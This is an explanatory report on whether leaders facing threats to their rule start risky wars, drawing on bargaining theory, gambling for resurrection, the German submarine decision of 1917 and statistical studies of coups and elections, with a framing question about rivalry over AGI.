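# Threats to regime survival as a cause of risky wars, and what the record implies for a rival's AGI

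## What a threatened leader stands to lose, and why war needs explaining

Political scientists and historians have long suspected that rulers in danger of losing power are more willing than others to go to war. A king who expects a revolution, or a general who expects his fellow officers to depose him, might gamble on a campaign that a secure ruler would refuse. The evidence on whether such fear causes wars is mixed.

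The question of whether threatened leaders start risky wars now also applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A leader who expects a rival country to build AGI first may also expect that country to gain a lead so large that nobody could resist it. Would he then fear for his rule as a dictator fears a coup, and would he fight because of it? Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on the answer, including mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. No government has yet gone to war over AGI, so the evidence has to come from leaders who faced other threats.

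### Office, regime and state

A leader may fear for his own office, for the regime or for the state. The office is his job. The regime is the group that rules, such as a party, a dynasty or a junta, together with the arrangements that keep it in power. The state is the country as an independent political unit.

British voters removed Winston Churchill from office in 1945 and American voters removed George H. W. Bush in 1992, each after a victory in war. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, attributes both defeats to voters' doubts about the economy. Both men lost office, but their countries' systems of government continued as before. In Mexico in 2000, only the regime was in danger. President Ernesto Zedillo had to step down that year because Mexican presidents serve a single term, but the election also ended seventy-one years of rule by his party, the PRI. In Finland in the autumn of 1939,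 the state was in danger. The Soviet Union had just imposed its terms on the Baltic countries and was demanding Finnish territory, so the threat to the government in Helsinki came from Moscow rather than from rivals at home.

The Finnish case mixes different kinds of threat more than the other two do, because a state that disappears takes its regime and its leader with it. Motives are then hard to identify. A leader who fights for a threatened state may be doing exactly what a secure leader would do, in which case fear for his own position doesn't explain the decision. Austria-Hungary in 1914 is notoriously hard to interpret, since the Habsburg dynasty had no country apart from the empire it was afraid of losing. The most important kind of threat for this report is a regime survival threat, meaning a danger, from inside or outside the country, that the ruling group will lose power altogether.

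How a leader loses power also matters. Removal can be regular, through an election, term limit, vote of confidence or lawful succession, or forcible, through a coup, revolution, assassination or foreign force. Scholars define these categories slightly differently. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's *Introducing Archigos*, which presents a dataset of the world's leaders from 1875 to 2004, puts direct removal by a foreign state in a separate category. It counts a coup by domestic forces as domestic even where people suspect foreign involvement, as in Iran under Mossadeq and Chile under Allende.

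Two leaders with the same chance of losing office can have very different amounts to lose, depending on how they would leave. Most leaders who leave lawfully go unpunished, while most who are removed by force face exile, prison or death. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's part in the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. A ruler such as Saddam Hussein could not expect a similar life after losing power.

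### Why some deal should beat fighting

A frightened leader still needs a reason to fight rather than bargain. Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift* how scholars used to consider a war explained once they had found what a state wanted, such as territory, prestige or an empire. The newer view treats war as a failure of bargaining. Its best-known statement is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which argues that because war is costly, some deal should exist that both sides prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't reach such a deal.

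Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each side. Neither will accept less than 40, so both prefer a deal to war if one side gets between 40 and 60 and the other gets the rest. These deals make up the bargaining range. It is 20 wide because a deal lets the two sides divide the 20 that war would cost them in total. In Fearon's notation, where p is country A's chance of winning and the costs cA and cB are shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB.

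Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, shows that being unhappy with the present border is not enough to cause war. At most one of the two countries can prefer fighting to keeping the border as it is, and the other would rather move the border than fight. A country with no hope of winning can still bargain. If A is certain to win, war still costs it 10 of the 100 at stake and leaves it with 90, so B can offer 91, keep 9, and leave both better off.

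The argument needs some assumptions, and in this account wars happen when one of them fails. One is that the two sides roughly agree on the odds. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even. In the terms of the example, a Russia that expects to win nine times in ten holds out for 80 and Japan holds out for 40, but there is only 100 to share. Talking would not have settled the disagreement, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win.

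A deal can also fail because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it, and no authority above the two states can enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and his example is again Finland. Stalin wanted, among other things, some tiny islands near Leningrad. They were hardly worth a war in themselves, but the Finns did not trust him to stop there once the islands had improved his position. Both sides would have liked to avoid the war that followed.

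War might also break out over something that can't be divided. Fearon doubts this happens often, because states can make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. But rule over a country seems to be one of the harder things to divide, since a ruling group mostly either keeps power or loses it. Fearon's own example is a dispute over which prince should take a throne, and he attributes even that indivisibility to domestic politics rather than to the issue itself.

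The last assumption is that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks few leaders have enjoyed it, with Hitler as a possible exception, and he finds the assumption plausible because leaders normally want to hold on to their territory and power. That reasoning fits a leader who will keep his power if he stays at peace much better than it fits one who expects to lose it anyway.

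### When the leader's sums differ from the country's

Fearon deliberately treated each state as a single actor, leaving out leaders' private benefits from war even though he thought they were very important in practice. Those benefits can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose fighting is worth 40 to a leader's country, and a war would also let him silence his opponents, which is worth another 25 to him. He wants at least 65 to stay at peace, but the other side would rather fight than give up more than 60, so no split suits both.

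A private gain removes the range of settlements both sides would accept only if it exceeds 20, the total cost of the war to the two sides. A gain of 15 would leave settlements from 55 to 60 available, so the likely result is peace on terms that favour the threatened leader. The gain must also be one that only war can bring. If a diplomatic triumph would silence the opposition just as well, he should choose that instead. The gain of 25 is an average over winning and losing, so if only victory would save him and the odds are even, victory has to be worth an extra 50 to him.

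In this example, a leader's indifference to other people's suffering is not enough to cause a war. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* presents Vladimir Putin as the model of an unaccountable ruler, free to ignore the losses his soldiers and citizens bear. But if a leader ignores his country's loss of 10, the least he will accept only rises from 40 to 50, and the other side will still concede up to 60. Even if both leaders ignored their countries' losses, an even split would leave neither with a reason to attack. Unaccountable rulers are easier to push into war, but there must also be some other cause.

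*Political Bias and War*, by the economists Jackson and Morelli, gives a more general version. It defines a leader's political bias as his share of what a war might win divided by his share of what it puts at risk. At a ratio of 1 he weighs war as the country would, and two such leaders can always find a payment that prevents it, if the treaty is binding. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 10 on each side and let the winner take 40 from the loser. By the paper's formula, a leader wants war once his ratio passes 1.5. An unbiased neighbour would pay up to 10 to avoid the fighting, which is enough to buy him off until his ratio passes 3 and he wants more than the neighbour will pay.

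The ratio can also drop below 1. Jackson and Morelli give the example of a politician who would lose office if his country lost a war. He weighs defeat more heavily than the country does, which makes him more careful. Whether a worried leader is dangerous therefore depends on what he expects to happen to him if he keeps the peace, and on whether a war could change it.

Fear of losing power might lead to war in three main ways. A leader who expects to fall may accept poor odds, because defeat can hardly make his fate worse. A leader who faces discontent may want a foreign conflict because the public supports its leaders in a crisis. And a leader who sees a foreign danger growing may attack early, because he cannot trust the rival's promises about how it will behave once it is stronger. Only the last could lead to war without any private gain to the leader, which is one reason it is so hard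 to tell apart from an ordinary war for the safety of the state.

### What would count as evidence

A list of rulers who were in trouble at home and went to war does little to show that the trouble caused the wars. Lake and Wan note that most older studies looked only at wars that had occurred. Once scholars also counted the pairs of states that could have fought and did not, war turned out to be rare, even between states with real quarrels. The same correction applies to leaders. Suppose threatened rulers started fifteen wars out of twenty. That is no evidence that threats cause war if three quarters of all rulers with a similar quarrel were under threat at the time. The useful comparison is with leaders who faced as serious a threat, had an enemy within reach and an army able to attack it, and stayed at peace.

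Even a good comparison can mislead about whether a threat to the regime caused the war. Neighbours may attack a regime because it is unstable, so that threat and war occur together even though the ruler took no gamble. An approaching war can also destabilise the regime. It therefore matters who attacked, and whether the trouble at home came before the decision to fight.

The other kind of evidence is what leaders said in private before they decided. Fearon reasoned that if leaders often revised their estimates of their chances of victory when an opponent refused to back down, diplomatic records should show them doing so, but he knew of no clear instance in any crisis. Similarly, if fear of losing power drove leaders to war, minutes, letters and diaries should show them discussing how war or peace would affect their hold on power. The absence of such discussions is weaker evidence than their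 presence, however, because few leaders will tell even their own ministers that they are going to war to stay in power.

Idi Amin's attack on Tanzania in 1978 shows how much can be inferred about a leader's motives without such records. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his second-in-command had a highly suspicious car accident, army units loyal to the man mutinied. Amin crushed the revolt, the survivors fled over the border, and he sent troops after them. Goemans treats the invasion as an attempt to deal with a threat from Amin's own army, and some physical evidence supports this. In an area where no Tanzanian troops had been, Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers. Their commanders concluded that these were executed mutineers, left there to look like battle casualties. Milton Obote gave the bluntest account of the motive,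 calling the invasion a desperate measure to save Amin from the failure of plots against his own army. But Obote was the president Amin had overthrown, and he was living in Tanzania. Amin himself described the invasion as a precaution against infiltration by exiles.

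## Why a leader about to fall may accept poor odds

If Obote was right about Amin, invading Tanzania was a bad bet for Uganda but a tolerable one for its president. Political scientists say a leader is gambling for resurrection when he takes a risk with poor odds because success would save him and failure would leave him little worse off than doing nothing. In the best-known model, from *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994), the leader is an agent whom the citizens can dismiss.

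Citizens want to remove leaders who start foolish wars and leaders who avoid necessary ones. They have trouble identifying either kind, because a leader knows far more than they do about the enemy and the army. But they can see how a conflict turned out, so they keep leaders who succeed and dismiss those who fail. This rule discourages foolish wars, but it is unfair to leaders who made the best available choice and were unlucky, and the citizens lose some good leaders as a result.

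Suppose a war is going badly and the leader knows that settling now on poor terms is best for the country. The citizens will count those terms as a failure and dismiss him. If he fights on, the war might still turn in his favor, and if it doesn't, he loses his job anyway. So he continues a war that the citizens would end if they knew what he knows.

Downs and Rocke describe this effect for wars already under way. To apply it to the start of a war, we must also assume that the leader expects to fall even if he keeps the peace, and that he thinks a victory abroad would solve his problems at home.

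Goemans and Fey (2008) point out in *Risky but Rational* that if citizens promised to spare any leader who cut his losses, nothing would hold them to the promise once the bad news arrived. Citizens' ignorance makes gambling more likely, but desperate leaders still gamble in the paper's own model, where no one has private information.

### When the odds are good enough

Let s be the leader's chance of keeping power if he stays at peace, v his chance after a victory and d his chance after a defeat. If p is the chance of winning the war, fighting improves his prospects when

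p·v + (1 − p)·d > s, which is the same as p > (s − d) / (v − d).

If v = 0.9 and d = 0.05, a leader with s = 0.2 does better by fighting whenever his chance of victory is above about 0.18 (0.15 divided by 0.85). A leader with s = 0.8 needs a chance above about 0.88. With the same army, the same enemy and even odds, only the insecure leader would attack. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans have tested whether real leaders behave this way when they fear a coup or a revolution.

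A wartime leader who is sure to fall if he settles has an s of zero, so any chance of victory is enough reason to keep fighting. But victory may not help a leader much. Churchill and Bush both lost office after winning. If v is only 0.5, the leader with s = 0.2 needs a chance of victory of about 0.33, and if v is no higher than s, he has nothing to gain from war. In 1982, Argentina's generals could hope that retaking the Falklands would restore their standing, but a ruler whose own officers are plotting against him over money or promotions has less reason to expect that.

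The formula leaves out how much the leader values power because that would multiply both sides equally. That value does matter if war makes governing less pleasant, as Glaeser (2006) assumes in *The Political Economy of Warfare*. A popular leader then has little reason to put up with a war, since he will probably stay in power without one. An unpopular leader is more willing to accept the unpleasantness, especially if he values office highly, which is one of Glaeser's reasons for expecting more wars from dictators. But in Glaeser's model, war helps the incumbent as soon as it begins, because people dislike changing leaders during a war, so the model is closer to diversionary war than to a bet on victory.

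Desperate leaders can also choose how much risk to take, for example by weakening one part of the front to attack at another, or by trying an untested weapon. Goemans and Fey score the result of a dispute from 0 to 1. The higher the score, the more likely each of the leader's backers is to support him, and he survives if a majority do. If he has 200 backers and each one's probability of supporting him equals the score, a guaranteed result of 0.4 gives him about an 8 per cent chance of survival by the paper's approximation. If he instead chooses a strategy equally likely to produce 0.2 or 0.6, his country does no better on average, but his own chance rises to about 46 per cent, because 0.6 would usually save him and 0.2 is hardly worse for him than 0.4.

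The same calculation makes a leader cautious when he is successful, without any change in his temperament. A guaranteed outcome of 0.6 gives him a 92 per cent chance of survival, and an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut that to about 54 per cent.

A losing leader's opponent could anticipate the gamble and offer him enough to make it unnecessary. Goemans and Fey find that this works only some of the time. If the losing leader needs a large share of the prize to satisfy his supporters, conceding that much would endanger the winning leader's own job, so the winner prefers to let him gamble.

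### What happens to leaders who fall

So far we have assumed that losing power is equally bad however it happens. Now let office be worth 1 to the leader, safe retirement 0, and exile, prison or death −2. Suppose our leader with s = 0.2 can retire safely if he falls in peacetime or after a victory, but will be punished if he falls after a defeat. Peace is still worth 0.2 to him and victory 0.9, but defeat is now worth 0.05 − (0.95 × 2) = −1.85. He should now fight only if his chance of winning is above about 0.75.

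If he faces punishment however he loses power, the value of peace drops to −1.4 and the threshold returns to 0.18. The punishment is just as severe, but it no longer gives him a reason to prefer peace. This is truncated punishment, in which losing a war can hardly worsen the fate a leader already expects. On these numbers, a believable offer of safe retirement in peacetime would raise the odds he demands about fourfold, as long as he would forfeit it by losing a war.

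In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans used this reasoning to explain why some governments refuse to end wars they are losing. He compared democracies, dictatorships and what he calls mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but exclude much of the population. In a companion article, *Fighting for Survival* (2000), he argued that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and suffer exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat.

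Suppose a government can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, which will bring either victory or a disaster for which any leader would be punished. Suppose also that a leader values keeping office at 1, losing it safely at 0 and being punished at −2. A democratic leader who would lose office but retire safely after a modest defeat should fight on only if the chance of victory is above two thirds. A dictator whose police can keep him in power after a modest defeat should settle at once. The leader of a mixed regime would be punished even for a modest defeat, so he should fight on however small the chance of victory.

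Goemans found that wars last longer, and kill more soldiers on both sides, when the loser is a mixed regime. His theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that fear of punishment caused it. Wars can also last longer because the armies are well matched or an enemy demands total surrender.

Leaders can also shift the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that interstate wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing government replaced its foreign minister. They suggest that a leader can blame the minister for the defeat and stay in power. But they tested only whether the wars ended sooner, not whether the leaders kept their jobs, and a leader who has already decided to make peace might well replace his foreign minister first. Still, if scapegoating works even some of the time, d is higher and settling is safer than a simple model of punishment assumes.

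### Why Germany asked for more as it did worse

Goemans and Fey look most closely at Germany in the First World War. Germany had an elected parliament, but landowners, industrialists, officials and officers kept control of the government. The Social Democrats became the largest party at the last election before the war, with 110 seats, but the ruling groups would not consider sharing power with them.

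A government whose chances of victory are falling should normally lower its demands. By November 1914, Germany's leaders had concluded that they could not beat all their enemies at once. Two years later their position was worse, but they were demanding more, including a higher monthly tribute from Belgium and the raw materials of the Campine, a Belgian coal region.

Goemans argues that Germany's rulers needed gains large enough to compensate the population for the war. They had ruled out political reform, so the compensation would have to be land and money: farms in annexed territory for soldiers and settlers, and indemnities from the defeated countries to spare Germans steep new taxes. As the sacrifices mounted, the rulers thought they needed to bring home more. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an insufficient peace would bring down the monarchy. Britain's rulers also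 had a working class to reward, but they were willing to extend the vote, so they could accept a less profitable peace. The act they passed in 1918 more than doubled the electorate.

By the end of 1916, German leaders thought only unrestricted submarine warfare could get them the peace they wanted. Their submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. This might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, they asked him where he expected Germany to be by autumn if it had not used its submarines. The foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, said he would be the first to reject the campaign if someone showed him another way to a reasonable peace. The Kaiser's council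 approved the campaign on 9 January 1917, and within three months President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

British ministers knew the campaign was likely, but they still demanded full reparation and an end to Prussian military rule, terms they knew Berlin would refuse. This is the case in the model where the winning side would rather face the gamble than make the concessions needed to prevent it.

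Goemans and Fey also consider whether Germany was afraid that its enemies would break any peace treaty. A government with that worry should have asked for territory that was easy to defend. Germany instead offered to restore Belgium, with conditions and over the army's objections, in exchange for the colonies it had lost, which would have been little use in another European war. It had also dropped a demand to protect the Flemish coast. But it still wanted a better border with Russia, which would have provided both security and land for settlers. On the whole, Germany seems to have been seeking compensation for the war more than preparing for another.

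They argue less convincingly against another explanation, that Germany wanted to show its resolve. They say Britain had nothing to learn from a third submarine campaign because Germany had already launched two and called both off under American pressure. But after backing down twice, Germany may have revealed a good deal about its resolve by refusing to back down again.

Nils Löffelbein's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2017) supports part of Goemans's account. Bethmann Hollweg believed that the population would not accept a peace without a reward after so much bloodshed. But the aims he pursued in private were much more modest than his public ones, and he hid them partly because nationalists were already calling him a weakling. These critics threatened his office but wanted to keep the regime. Löffelbein attributes the growth of German aims largely to the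 rising power of the army command under Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who took over in August 1916.

Two later events fit Goemans's explanation poorly. In May 1917 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann threatened revolution unless the government gave up its plans for annexation. Those plans were supposedly meant to placate the workers, but the workers' main party wanted them dropped. German aims were greatest in 1918, after Russia's collapse had improved Germany's prospects, and any government might demand more when it expects to win. Goemans's explanation is most convincing for the winter of 1916–17, when demands and prospects moved in opposite directions.

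### Losses and the appetite for risk

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, could explain the submarine decision without reference to anyone's hold on power. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses from some reference point, and that they will take risks to escape a loss that they would not take to make a gain. On this view, German leaders took the risk because they were losing.

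In the standard test, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that will save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Other participants get the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 certain to die under one programme and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die under the other. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers*, researchers put the question to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Israel and Canada. When the question was about deaths, 82 per cent of the Belgians, 68 per cent of the Israelis and 79 per cent of the Canadians took the risky option, compared with 40, 53 and 34 per cent when it was about lives saved.

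Experience in politics doesn't seem to remove the habit. *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, which reports experiments with serving politicians in the same three countries, found them more inclined than other people to persist with a choice because they had already invested in it. That tendency would also help explain why leaders prolong failing wars. However, *How politicians make decisions under risk* found that politicians departed less from strict rationality than students did, and were less drawn to risk when they faced losses. Neither study tested politicians who faced a choice between war and prison.

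*Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* (Taliaferro 2004) applies prospect theory to great-power interventions in distant regions. Taliaferro argues that leaders begin these interventions, and persist in them as losses mount, because they are unwilling to let their state lose power or prestige.

Both explanations predict that a losing government will be reckless, so recklessness alone isn't enough to show which is right. A better test is to compare leaders whose countries face the same loss but whose own positions differ. If Taliaferro is right, a leader certain of staying in power should gamble about as readily as one who is about to fall, while Goemans's explanation implies that he should gamble less readily. Another test is to look at cases where the leader's prospects change but the country's position doesn't. A ruler who refuses every compromise until someone offers him safe exile,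 and then accepts a compromise, was probably thinking about his own future.

These tests require researchers to decide in advance what counts as a loss. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, a study of Dutch members of parliament, notes that this is a problem because politicians care about both votes and policy, and may be ahead on one and behind on the other. If the loss that matters to a leader is losing office, prospect theory predicts almost the same behaviour as Goemans does. What counts as a loss is also unclear in the German case. Germany's demands went far beyond its 1914 borders, so giving them up would not have been a loss compared with its position before the war. But its troops already occupied Belgium and Poland, and by 1916 withdrawing might have felt like a loss.

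Research on civil wars shows how hard it is to separate leaders' fear of punishment from their inability to write off what they have already spent. Prorok studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders who bore responsibility for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. Either motive could explain this. Prorok also found that responsible leaders were more likely than others to be punished when the war went badly, so they had good reason to be afraid, but what they had already spent may also have influenced them.

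A leader can also exploit other people's dislike of losses. Zhou, Hein Goemans and Michael Weintraub ran survey experiments in Argentina and Chile about disputed territory in Antarctica. Respondents accepted more risk when the researchers presented the dispute as a loss to avert, but stories about who had owned the land in the past had no such effect. In the formula's terms, a ruler who persuades his public that the nation is recovering something stolen may raise his chance of surviving a failed attempt.

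Politics may attract people who like risk. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* reports a survey from late 2011 in which members of the Bundestag were far keener on risk than the public, and keener even than the self-employed. This could help explain why leaders take chances, but not why threatened leaders would take more of them than secure ones.

### Knowing the odds, and who decides

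The p in the formula is the leader's own estimate, which may be wrong. A secure leader with s = 0.8 will attack if he believes his chance of victory is 0.9, even if it is really 0.2. His war will look like a desperate gamble afterwards, but he attacked because he misjudged the odds. To show that a leader gambled for resurrection, a historian has to establish that the leader knew the odds were poor.

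The evidence for January 1917 is fairly good. Bethmann Hollweg told the deciding council that great military strokes would not be enough to win the war. The day before, Hindenburg had summed up a meeting with Ludendorff and the naval chief of staff by saying that they expected war with America. Some of the gloomiest statements that Goemans and Fey quote deserve less weight, because they come from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the defeat, when each had a reputation to protect. The admirals, however, promised to bring Britain to the conference table before American help could arrive. Ludendorff doubted that the submarines would bring Britain to its knees, but he hoped for a shipping shortage severe enough to produce what he called a sensible peace.

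A year later Ludendorff was more confident. Gerwarth's review of David Stevenson's *1917* describes him in November 1917 looking forward to a decisive victory in the west, with Russia nearly out of the war and German divisions free to move. He wanted to attack by early March, before the Americans arrived in strength. A secure government with the same information might have done the same, so the 1918 offensive is weaker evidence for gambling for resurrection than the submarine campaign.

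The formula also assumes that one person decides. Bethmann Hollweg thought the submarine campaign risked Germany's existence, but he gave way when Hindenburg and Ludendorff insisted on it. Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of the Reichstag, had written in his diary on 20 December that Bethmann Hollweg would soon lose the chancellorship unless he yielded. If Hanssen was right, Bethmann Hollweg protected his office by agreeing to a gamble that was meant to save the regime but that he believed might destroy the state.

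Generals are not always bolder than civilian leaders. After the Battle of the Marne in 1914, the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted to tell the public how bad the military position was, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg refused. Sekeris (2010) finds that between 1975 and 2001 international conflict was more likely in countries where the head of state or the defence minister was a military officer. He attributes this to less believable promises of restraint rather than a taste for gambling. In his model, separating the decision to arm from the decision to attack makes those promises more believable, and an officer in high office removes the separation. The pattern may also arise because countries with dangerous neighbours are more inclined to put officers in charge.

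Generals may also gamble out of professional habit. *Absolute Destruction*, a history of German military culture, attributes the offensive of March 1918 to the army's learned habit of seeking total victory through violence. When the offensive failed, the high command kept attacking until the army was exhausted, then called for a last battle inside Germany. Officers with this habit would have taken similar risks even if the regime had nothing to fear from its own people.

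## Fear of a coup or revolution: the statistical record

Germany in 1917 was only one frightened government, and it was already at war. Testing whether insecure leaders generally start more conflicts requires a long list of leaders that includes secure and peaceful ones. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans have analysed such lists twice. They first concluded that insecure leaders are more peaceful than secure ones, and eight years later that the effect of insecurity depends on how the leader expects to lose power.

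### Why insecurity seemed to bring peace

In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans studied 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. They treated each year of each leader's rule as a separate case. The United States has two entries for 1953, one for Truman and one for Eisenhower, and the crisis it began with Guatemala that year is recorded only under Eisenhower. A crisis means a threat or use of force against another country, which can be much less serious than a war.

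The risk of losing office may lead a leader to start a crisis, but a crisis may also raise that risk, so a simple comparison of secure and insecure leaders would be misleading. Chiozza and Goemans therefore first estimated how likely each leader was to lose office and to start a crisis in a given year, using factors such as regime type, economic growth, civil war, and the leader's age and time in power. They then tested whether the estimated risk of losing office helped predict crises, and whether the estimated risk of a crisis helped predict loss of office.

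The second step works only if something affects a leader's hold on power without affecting his readiness for conflict in any other way. The researchers used age as one such factor. Suppose old leaders are more likely to leave office soon and also start fewer crises. If age has no effect of its own on aggression, the prospect of leaving must be holding them back. The researchers made the same assumption about how long leaders usually last in a given country and about whether past conflicts ended in victory, defeat or a draw. To estimate the reverse effect, of crises on leaders' survival, they used great-power status, the number of borders and the time since the country's last crisis.

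The results went against the theory of gambling for resurrection. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. The average leader had only about a 1 per cent chance of starting one in any year, so these are differences between small probabilities. They appeared in every type of regime. Going from a high risk of removal to a medium one raised the chance of starting a crisis by about 70 per cent in regimes in turmoil and by about 80 per cent in democracies and autocracies.

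The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson had already suggested a reason in 1995. If a leader can lose his job by losing a war, he should start one when he has enough support to survive a defeat. Chiozza and Goemans also cite a 1991 study by Gaubatz, who found that democracies tend to enter wars early in the electoral cycle, when their leaders have least to fear from voters.

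This reasoning could explain why democracies start fewer crises. In the 2003 estimates, a democratic leader's chance of starting one was about 0.7 per cent a year, roughly half an autocrat's. The difference disappeared after controlling for democratic leaders' greater risk of losing office, which suggests that they started fewer crises because their citizens could easily remove them.

Economic growth had two opposite effects. It made leaders safer, which made them more likely to start a crisis, but among equally safe leaders, those with growing economies started fewer. These effects roughly cancelled out, so simply comparing booms with slumps would have shown no connection with conflict.

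Leaders whose conflicts ended in victory, or even in a draw, were less likely to lose office afterwards, which supports one part of the gambling argument. Insecure leaders therefore had something to gain by winning, but they were still less likely than secure ones to take the chance.

The model correctly classified whether a leader started a crisis in a given year in 96.5 per cent of cases. But crises were so rare that always predicting no crisis would also have been right almost every time.

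### Coups are not like elections

The 2003 study treated a lost election and a coup as the same event. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans separated them because leaders who lose power in different ways can expect very different treatment afterwards. They also extended the period to 2003 and examined 342 occasions on which a leader started a crisis, or about four a year worldwide.

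| How the leader lost office | Exiled, jailed or killed | None of these |
|---|---|---|
| Forcible removal | about 80% | about 20% |
| Regular removal | about 7% | about 93% |

A leader with a 30 per cent chance of forcible removal this year therefore has about a 24 per cent chance of exile, prison or death. For a leader with a 30 per cent chance of losing an election, the figure is about 2 per cent. Some of the gap follows from the definitions, since an assassinated leader counts as both removed by force and dead. Exile is also a broad category that can include a comfortable life abroad. But the gap is much too wide for either point to explain it away.

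Truncated punishment should therefore apply mainly to leaders who fear forcible removal, since those who fear losing an election still have a safe retirement to protect. The 2011 results fit this prediction. A higher risk of regular removal made leaders less likely to start a crisis, as in the earlier study, while a higher risk of forcible removal made them more likely to. For an average mixed regime, raising the risk of forcible removal from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 raised the chance of starting a crisis by about two thirds, from 8.1 to 13.6 per cent. Across the range of risk usual for autocracies, the chance rose by only about a third, from 6.9 to 9.1 per cent.

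In these estimates, the effect is real but not overwhelming. Even the mixed-regime leader with a 3 in 10 risk of violent overthrow would have only about a 14% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. If a hundred such leaders each ruled for a year, the extra danger would add only five or six crises.

Both studies can be right about their data. Suppose secure leaders rule for a total of 1,000 years and start 20 crises, while insecure leaders rule for the same total and start 10. Insecure leaders as a group then start crises at half the secure rate. But suppose the danger they face is an election in 900 of those years and a coup in the other 100, and that they start 5 crises under each threat. The leaders who fear a coup then start crises at two and a half times the secure rate. Most leaders leave office by regular means, so a study that counts every exit alike mainly measures the effect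 of elections and other lawful departures.

The 2003 finding therefore still holds for the insecurity of a politician facing voters, but not for that of a ruler facing a coup or revolution, which is usually closer to a threat to regime survival. The match is imperfect because the statistics sort leaders by how they lose office and can't directly show whether the ruling group fell with them. A palace coup may replace one general with another and leave the same officers in charge, while Mexico's PRI regime lost power through an election.

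### When the real enemy is at home

Truncated punishment is one reason fear of a coup might lead to conflict. Another, which Chiozza and Goemans call fighting for survival, is that the conflict may weaken the people who want to overthrow the ruler. These domestic enemies may be his main target, even though he is fighting in another country. He can send disloyal regiments to the front, chase exiles across the border, or try to replace a neighbouring ruler who is sheltering his opponents.

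A ruler who goes to war because he fears a coup may not need to win. If he has a 20 per cent chance of keeping power at peace, and a 30 per cent chance after a lost war that has killed or scattered the plotters, he is more likely to keep power by fighting even if he is certain to lose. The threshold formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that defeat leaves a leader worse off than peace.

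Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 fits this idea better than it fits a bet on victory. He could have benefited without defeating Tanzania, by catching the mutineers who had fled there and keeping the rest of the army busy away from the capital. His soldiers looted the Kagera region, which may have helped keep them content. But Tanzania counterattacked with the help of Ugandan exiles and took Kampala in April 1979. Amin lost power and fled into a comfortable exile, which he might not have had if the mutiny had succeeded. He died in Saudi Arabia in 2003.

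Exiles and neighbours played a similar part in nineteenth-century Central America, whose leaders Chiozza and Goemans study in their 2011 book. In 1876 Justo Rufino Barrios, the president of Guatemala, invaded El Salvador and helped put Rafael Zaldívar in power. A friendly president there was useful to a ruler whose opponents could gather across the border. But in 1885 Zaldívar resisted Barrios's attempt to unite Central America by force, and Barrios died in battle while invading El Salvador again.

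Anwar Sadat's position in Egypt before the war of October 1973 was less desperate than Amin's. He became president in 1970 and arrested a group of powerful rivals, including the war minister, the following year. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967. Sadat promised that 1971 would be the year of decision, but it passed without a war or a settlement, and students protested in the streets. He also had a large army waiting to fight, and its officers had a humiliating defeat to avenge. In October 1972 he dismissed another war minister, Mohamed Sadek, who opposed his plan for a limited attack.

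Under that plan, the army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far side, within the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. Sadat hoped this would be enough to restart diplomacy. The crossing succeeded, but by the ceasefire Israeli forces had crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army. The war was still a triumph for Sadat at home. He had chosen an aim that his army could achieve, and a military result between a draw and a defeat was enough to strengthen him.

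But Sadat also had an ordinary reason to fight. Egypt wanted Sinai back, and his attempts to negotiate its return had failed. A president with no enemies at home might have launched the same attack. The threat to Sadat's rule may have affected the timing, or his willingness to take the risk, without being the main cause. The same is true of many threatened rulers who also have a serious dispute with a neighbour.

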